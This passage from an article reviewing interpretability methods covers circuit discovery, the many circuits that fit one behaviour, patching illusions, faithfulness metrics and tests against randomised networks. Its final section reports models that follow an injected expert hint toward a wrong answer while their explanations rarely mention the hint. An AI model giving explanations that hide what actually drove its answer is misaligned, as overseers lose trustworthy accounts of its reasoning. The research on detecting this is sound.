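| Back-patching helps by disrupting a wrong answer | Insert a vector from an unrelated prompt in the same layers. It should repair about as many failures. |

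The experiment with a late bridge would be the most useful for studying the failures in large models. Researchers could insert a vector for "John Lennon" into the query about "Imagine" at successively later layers and record the layer at which the model stops answering "Yoko Ono". The vector would have to come from an early layer and from a text that doesn't mention a spouse, because otherwise it might already contain the answer.

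If the model still succeeded with the bridge inserted at layer 20, a bridge that normally arrives at layer 15 would not be too late. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the later layers might store the fact but be unable to read a vector from an early layer.

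## What a passed test leaves undecided

An explanation that fails the access check in the full model is wrong, however well it predicts the output. A successful intervention shows only that the model did what the explanation predicted, and a different explanation may predict the same result. For example, if changing the previous-token information in an induction head's key changes the word the model copies, the head uses that information, but the result doesn't show whether another head was also doing the same job.

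### Two components that copy the same input

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X. To test a circuit, we set every component outside it to 0.

The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B each reproduce the model perfectly. Both components have access to X, so the access check can't distinguish the two circuits. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help either, because the two are the same size and swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged.

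Setting A to a fixed value does separate the explanations. A circuit that leaves A out predicts that this will have no effect.

| | Output normally | With A set to 0 | With A set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | X | X | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | X | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with B only | X | X | X |
| Circuit with A and B | X | X | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components is right in every column, but a researcher who had chosen the smallest faithful circuit would have discarded it. An ordinary ablation, which sets A to 0, would make A look idle. Self-repair can have the same effect, but here B was already copying X before the ablation and doesn't change in response to it.

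Further experiments can only reduce the number of explanations that predict every result exactly. In this example we know which experiments to add, but finding the right interventions is hard in a large network, where a backup route may work on some inputs and not on others. Until someone finds them, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit ("either A or B is enough") instead of picking one.

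### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many circuit explanations fit a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that made no errors.

They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If we count values of 1 and above as "on", the neuron computes OR. If we count only 2 as "on", it computes AND. The later neurons must fit whichever reading we choose, but often more than one choice works. The circuits had 536 consistent readings each on average, and about 45,500 in total.

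Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit didn't produce a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that might hold their intermediate results. They tested each match by swapping values between inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so the kind of intervention that settles the "A or B" example could not single out one algorithm here.

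As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These counts overstate how many different mechanisms there are. Two circuits can differ by a single connection, and Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so errorless performance is easier to achieve than in a language model. Still, the experiment shows that an explanation can score perfectly on these tests without being the only one that does.

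### One behaviour, many circuits

Two 2026 studies of language models seem to draw opposite conclusions from this problem. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether two competent analysts would describe the same behaviour in the same way. This matters in practice because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems.

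Mahale ran automatic circuit discovery on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, varying the connection-scoring method, the ablation method, the counterfactual, the performance measure, the size threshold, the prompt format and the sample of prompts. Every setting came from published code, and Mahale fixed the plan in advance. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate it and how large it is.

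| Statements compared | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Layers and size | 73.2% |
| Layers and size, same measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Layers only | 57.3% |
| Layers only, circuits of the same size | 27.1% |

Random circuits of equal size disagreed about the layers 38.2 percent of the time, so the discovered circuits carry some information. But the most common statement covered only 41.1 percent of the analyses, and Mahale's loosest standard for official documentation required 80 percent.

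The most common statement described a large circuit dominated by early layers, and the next most common described a small circuit dominated by late layers. Mahale calls these contradictory. Both may be partial descriptions, since the known circuit has early heads that help find the repeated name and late heads that copy the other name. Either statement would still mislead someone who read it alone.

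*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies the same analysis to prompts made from different tokens. Each prompt contains five random tokens, a target, ten more random tokens and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. The paper sorts tokens into four groups by how common they are in the training text and adds a mixed group. It then extracts three circuits per group from each of five Pythia models, 75 in all.

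The circuits looked different, and in the largest model three extractions from the same group had only 21 to 27 percent of their connections in common. Yet across the five models, a circuit's average score on the test prompts of another extraction from its group was 99.0 to 101.7 percent of its score on its own prompts.

To test whether connections found for only one group helped that group in particular, the study added them to the connections shared by all the groups. The added connections improved accuracy on other groups 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own. In the four larger models, adding the connections found for at least three of the five groups recovered at least 99 percent of the accuracy missing with the fully shared connections alone.

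The researchers ran a control experiment to check that the method can detect different mechanisms. They trained small models to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLP layers. Connections specific to one rule then gave no benefit on the other.

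### What each study implies about the other

Mahale argues that the differing circuits in GPT-2 small can't be one mechanism in different forms, because they get different prompts right. Agreement between them was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A third of the circuits had only ten connections and were right about half the time, so they hardly explain a behaviour the full model gets right 99 percent of the time. The largest circuits were right about 95 percent of the time, but two circuits that rarely fail could share a mechanism and still fail on different prompts.

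The corresponding figure in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* has the same weakness. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 percent of prompts. But the circuits' average accuracy was 88 to 96 percent, so they would agree in this way on about 79 to 92 percent of prompts even if their mistakes were unrelated.

The study also swapped the vector at the last position between prompts with common and rare tokens. In the larger models, the answer followed the swapped vector at least 94 percent of the time. However, that figure comes from the last layer in some models and the third from last in others, where the vector may already hold the answer regardless of how the model found it. The experiments that added connections are better evidence, especially together with the control.

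A small overlap between circuits is poor evidence that they work differently. The median pair in Mahale's study shared only 4 percent of its connections, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 small solves the task in many ways. Mahale's results do show that even if the model uses one mechanism, an analyst's description of it can depend heavily on the settings. The main comparison in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* would not reveal this, because it used one discovery method and one threshold per model.

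The same transfer test could be run on Mahale's more accurate circuits. If connections found under only one set of choices helped equally under another, the disagreement would be mostly about description. Both studies are also narrow. Mahale covers one model and one task, and the other covers one family of models, with a smaller replication on choosing between "is" and "are".

### When patching creates the effect

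An intervention can also make a model do something it doesn't normally do. This is a particular risk when researchers patch one direction in a component's activations rather than the whole component. If $u_B$ is the vector on the input they are changing, $u_A$ the vector on the other input, and $v$ a direction of length one, the patched vector is

$$u_B + (v \cdot u_A - v \cdot u_B)\,v .$$

Some methods train the direction $v$ until the patch changes the output in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction found this way may not be one the model uses.

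Their toy network takes a number $x$ and computes three hidden values. The first and third are copies of $x$, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second value plus the third, so it equals $x$, and the first value has no effect. When $x = 1$, we can try to change the output from 1 to 5 by patching in hidden values from a run with $x = 5$.

| Run | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
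| $x = 1$ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| $x = 5$ | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| $x = 1$, third value patched | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| $x = 1$, direction halfway between the first and second patched | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Both patches work perfectly. But in the last row, patching along the direction takes the change in the first value, which the output ignores, and writes part of it into the second value, which is otherwise always 0, so the patch relies on a path that the network itself never uses.

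MLP layers are a likely place for misleading patching results because many directions in their wide hidden layer don't affect the layer's output. In the indirect-object task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributes almost nothing. They also found a direction in the residual stream that held up in further experiments, so patching a direction can work.

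The same effect may explain why researchers can make a model state a new fact by slightly changing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store the old one. According to Makelov and colleagues, such an edit can work by activating a dormant route.

To check for a dormant route, researchers remove the part of the direction that the next layer ignores and patch only the rest. If most of the effect disappears, they suspect that the original patch worked through such a route.

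Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the third value is plainly the one that matters, but part of its direction is a combination of the second and third values that cancels in the output. Without that part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5.

The mixed direction does better on this test, with 2.6, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues say the original code makes this problem worse by first rescaling the remaining part to length one. But in the toy network, rescaling restores the full effect for both directions, so the rescaled test can't distinguish them either.

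Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the directions in MLP layers produced the predicted name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, while the unpatched model does the task correctly 91.6 percent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the patch shifted the scores of the two names. Wu and colleagues regard an accuracy this low as a failure to find anything, which would make the MLP result a poor example of a convincing illusion.

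Both groups expect such directions to be common, but they disagree about what a successful patch should show. Makelov and colleagues think it should locate information that the model uses in a normal run. Wu and colleagues consider any direction that controls behaviour a real fact about the network, and see no reason why such a direction should avoid parts that the next layer ignores. A dormant route may be useful to someone who only wants to control the model, but it can't support a claim about what the model normally uses.

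### Scores and statistical tests

The same circuit can also pass or fail depending on the ablation method. In the "A or B" example, the circuit with only A is always right if the test sets B to 0. If the test sets B to 1, the output is always 1, and the circuit is right only when X is 1. If B's value comes from a random input and both values of X are equally common, the circuit is right 75 percent of the time.

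*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that published methods for measuring faithfulness are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation. It concludes that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform.

Standardising one choice wouldn't solve this. In Mahale's study, the combination of ablation method and counterfactual accounted for 79 percent of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale). Yet using the same ablation method reduced disagreement between the statements by only 3 percentage points, while using the same performance measure reduced it by 14. With one performance measure, 78 percent of analyses produced no circuit, while with another almost all produced one.

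Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned some common expectations about circuits into formal tests. A circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should depend on that circuit rather than on the rest of the network, and the circuit should have no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into a model by hand, matched these criteria well. Because the right answer is known for these circuits, they also serve as a check on the tests. Circuits discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

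*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this approach by comparing a trained model with randomised versions of it. Its title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social perception in the brain scan of a dead fish. If a method produces an equally good explanation for a network with random weights, its success on the trained network means little. With $B$ random networks, the proposed p-value is

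$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper compared probes on trained models with probes on randomised ones. In BERT, probes on every layer did better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies. In Pythia-160M, a probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the locations of named places. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, and the trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones.

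The input may already contain much of what a probe finds, so beating chance is a low standard. Even a comparison with random networks can't distinguish between explanations that both fit the trained model. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B would get the same p-value.

### What result would count against the claim?

Eftekharizadeh proposed in *What Would Falsify It?* (September 2026) that researchers decide in advance which result would defeat a claim about what a model uses, and that they compare each positive result with the result of a control. The control should match the intervention as closely as possible but lack the specific information in question. Only the difference between the two results supports the claim.

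To test whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused that answer, Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations mentioned the expert in less than 7 percent of cases. A model might still use the hint internally when it explains its answer.

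One experiment copied internal values from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it. This shifted the explanation's next-word prediction by 0.194, compared with 0.189 when the values came from a run where the expert named a different wrong option. Almost the whole effect therefore came from inserting values from another run, regardless of which option the expert had named there.

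Another experiment tested directions meant to encode which option the expert named. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions captured 95 percent of the variation. Erasing them had a small but measurable effect, 0.28 percent of the effect of changing the hint itself, and this was larger than the effect of erasing random directions with similar statistics. But erasing directions fitted the same way to scrambled labels had 61 to 76 percent as large an effect. The rule set in advance required this share to be clearly below 50 percent, so the claim failed. With only the random directions as a control, the effect would have looked specific to the hint.

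One result passed the test. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the value along the direction with the one for a different hint had a tiny effect, though larger than that of either control. However, the edit was about three times as large as the one with scrambled labels and about twelve times as large as the one with random directions. The size of the edit could explain the effect, so passing the test didn't establish the claim either.

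The standard depends on how well the control matches, and a perfect match is rarely possible. Scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options the method could compare directly. Changing the hint altered both the option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain, so the experiments can't show which of the two matters.

Under this standard, a failed test also means only that the claim is "not established" for the intervention tested. Eftekharizadeh edited one direction at one position, in the layer where the hint was easiest to read. In Llama-3.2-3B this was layer 2, which may be far from where an explanation would use the hint. The model could still use the hint in a later layer, at several positions together, or in a form that no single direction captures.
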